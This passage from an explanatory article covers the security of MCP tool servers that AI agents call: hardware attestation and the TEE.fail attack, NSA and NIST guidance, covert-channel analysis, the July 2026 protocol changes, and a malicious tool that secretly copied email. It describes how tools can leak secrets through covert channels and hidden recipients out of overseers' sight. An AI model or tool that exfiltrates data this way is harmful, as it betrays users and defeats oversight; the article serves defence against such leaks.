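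Apple has used a similar arrangement since 2024 for some AI requests its devices send to its servers. Third-party tools are much further behind. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that each MCP server publish a document that hosts can verify before connecting, but reports that public servers don't currently do this, so the host has to rely on a substitute signed on the user's side. There also seems to be no public evidence that hardware attestation is common among these servers.

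The hardware also has weaknesses. The strength of its evidence depends on the quality of the protected environment, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the manufacturer. In 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract the keys that sign attestation reports on some Intel processors and use them to forge reports. This matters a lot if the tool's operator owns the machine, but less if they rent it from a cloud company and can't touch it.

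### What the NSA and NIST recommend

In May 2026 the NSA published guidance on MCP. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that a server that users already trust can often change what it does without asking for approval again. Among its recommendations are to:

- review the code of MCP servers under an organisation's strictest audit process
- prefer local servers for private data
- run each tool in a sandbox, and send outside connections through a proxy that permits only specific addresses and access methods
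- limit the length and rate of outputs
- record every call with its exact inputs and, where possible, a hash of the result
- keep an inventory of tools and their versions.

The code review could have caught postmark-mcp, especially if the organisation repeated it for each update, but the proxy and the record of inputs would not have. The NSA also recommends signing messages, which protects them from tampering in transit but not from the server that receives them.

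NIST's catalogue of security measures, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, covers covert channels, which the NSA paper doesn't discuss. Under measure SC-31, an organisation looks for possible covert channels and estimates their maximum bandwidth. It can then test which ones an attacker could exploit, reduce their bandwidth to a chosen limit, and measure that bandwidth in the working system, because laboratory figures may be very different.

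NIST considers covert channel analysis worthwhile where information could cross between security domains without authorisation, as in a system that holds export-controlled information and connects to outside networks. A company's agent that reads confidential files and calls a tool from an unknown developer is similar. NIST thinks developers are best placed to find the channels. For agents, that should mean the developers of the host application, since a malicious tool's author has no reason to report a channel.

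Few organisations have to do any of this. NIST sets baseline measures for systems where a failure would do low, moderate or high harm, and CSF Tools' *SC-31* shows that none of these baselines includes covert channel analysis.

### What changed in July 2026

The version of MCP released on 28 July 2026 removed sessions. Previously, a host and server first exchanged messages to set up a connection for later calls. Now each request contains everything the server needs to process it.

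Requests sent over the web must name the tool in a header, a label outside the main message, so a gateway can block a tool without reading the message. It still has to read the message to check what data is leaving. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that gateways now have to inspect every call, not just the start of a session.

A server's list of tools should also no longer vary between connections, and the new version recommends a fixed order. An overseer can therefore compare hashes of the list from day to day with fewer false alarms. Two organisations could also compare their lists to check whether an operator is treating them differently.

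A server can still remember earlier calls under a protocol without sessions, so such a protocol doesn't enforce Lampson's rule against memory. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, a server can keep information between calls by giving the agent a handle, a piece of text that the agent returns with a later request. The overseer can see the handle, which makes some of this memory visible, but a remote operator can store everything the server receives without using a handle. For local tools, dropping sessions should make it easier to start a fresh copy for each call, at least when the tool doesn't need to remember anything.

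Handles are also new secrets to protect. Kale warns that someone who reads a handle in the conversation or inserts one may be able to use it as a credential.

The new version also begins to phase out the protocol's logging feature. The Model Context Protocol change list recommends other logging systems instead. Overseers lose little evidence of leaks, because a tool could always omit a leak from its own log.

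None of the listed changes lets a host verify a tool's code. The project had already explained in March that hosts must treat a server's descriptions of how its tools behave as untrusted hints by default (Model Context Protocol, 2026). SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the revision as moving important security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

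### Are slow covert channels worth the effort?

One view is that overseers should ignore covert channels for now, because attackers don't need them when they can add a hidden recipient to an email, a method that Koi called "embarrassingly simple". On this view, a week spent estimating the capacity of timing channels would be better spent pinning versions and checking delivery logs, which would have stopped or exposed a real leak.

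The opposing view is that the passwords and keys agents handle are small enough to leak quickly, even through channels the Orange Book considered acceptable. Attackers will also have more reason to use covert channels as overseers close the easier routes. Some defences are hard to add later because they affect how the host runs tools and the format of requests.

The first view seems right for most overseers today, because slowing down a timing channel achieves nothing if the tool can send its author any data directly. The second view is more convincing for an organisation that already restricts and inspects everything its tools send, and whose secrets are valuable enough for an attacker to spend a long time extracting them.

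Some precautions are easy enough to take before then. A tool that never receives a key can't leak it by any route. If a tool needs a key, the overseer can replace it often. A tool leaking 0.001 bits per second could send only about 86 bits of a 256-bit key in a day, so a key that expired daily would be useless before the rest arrived.
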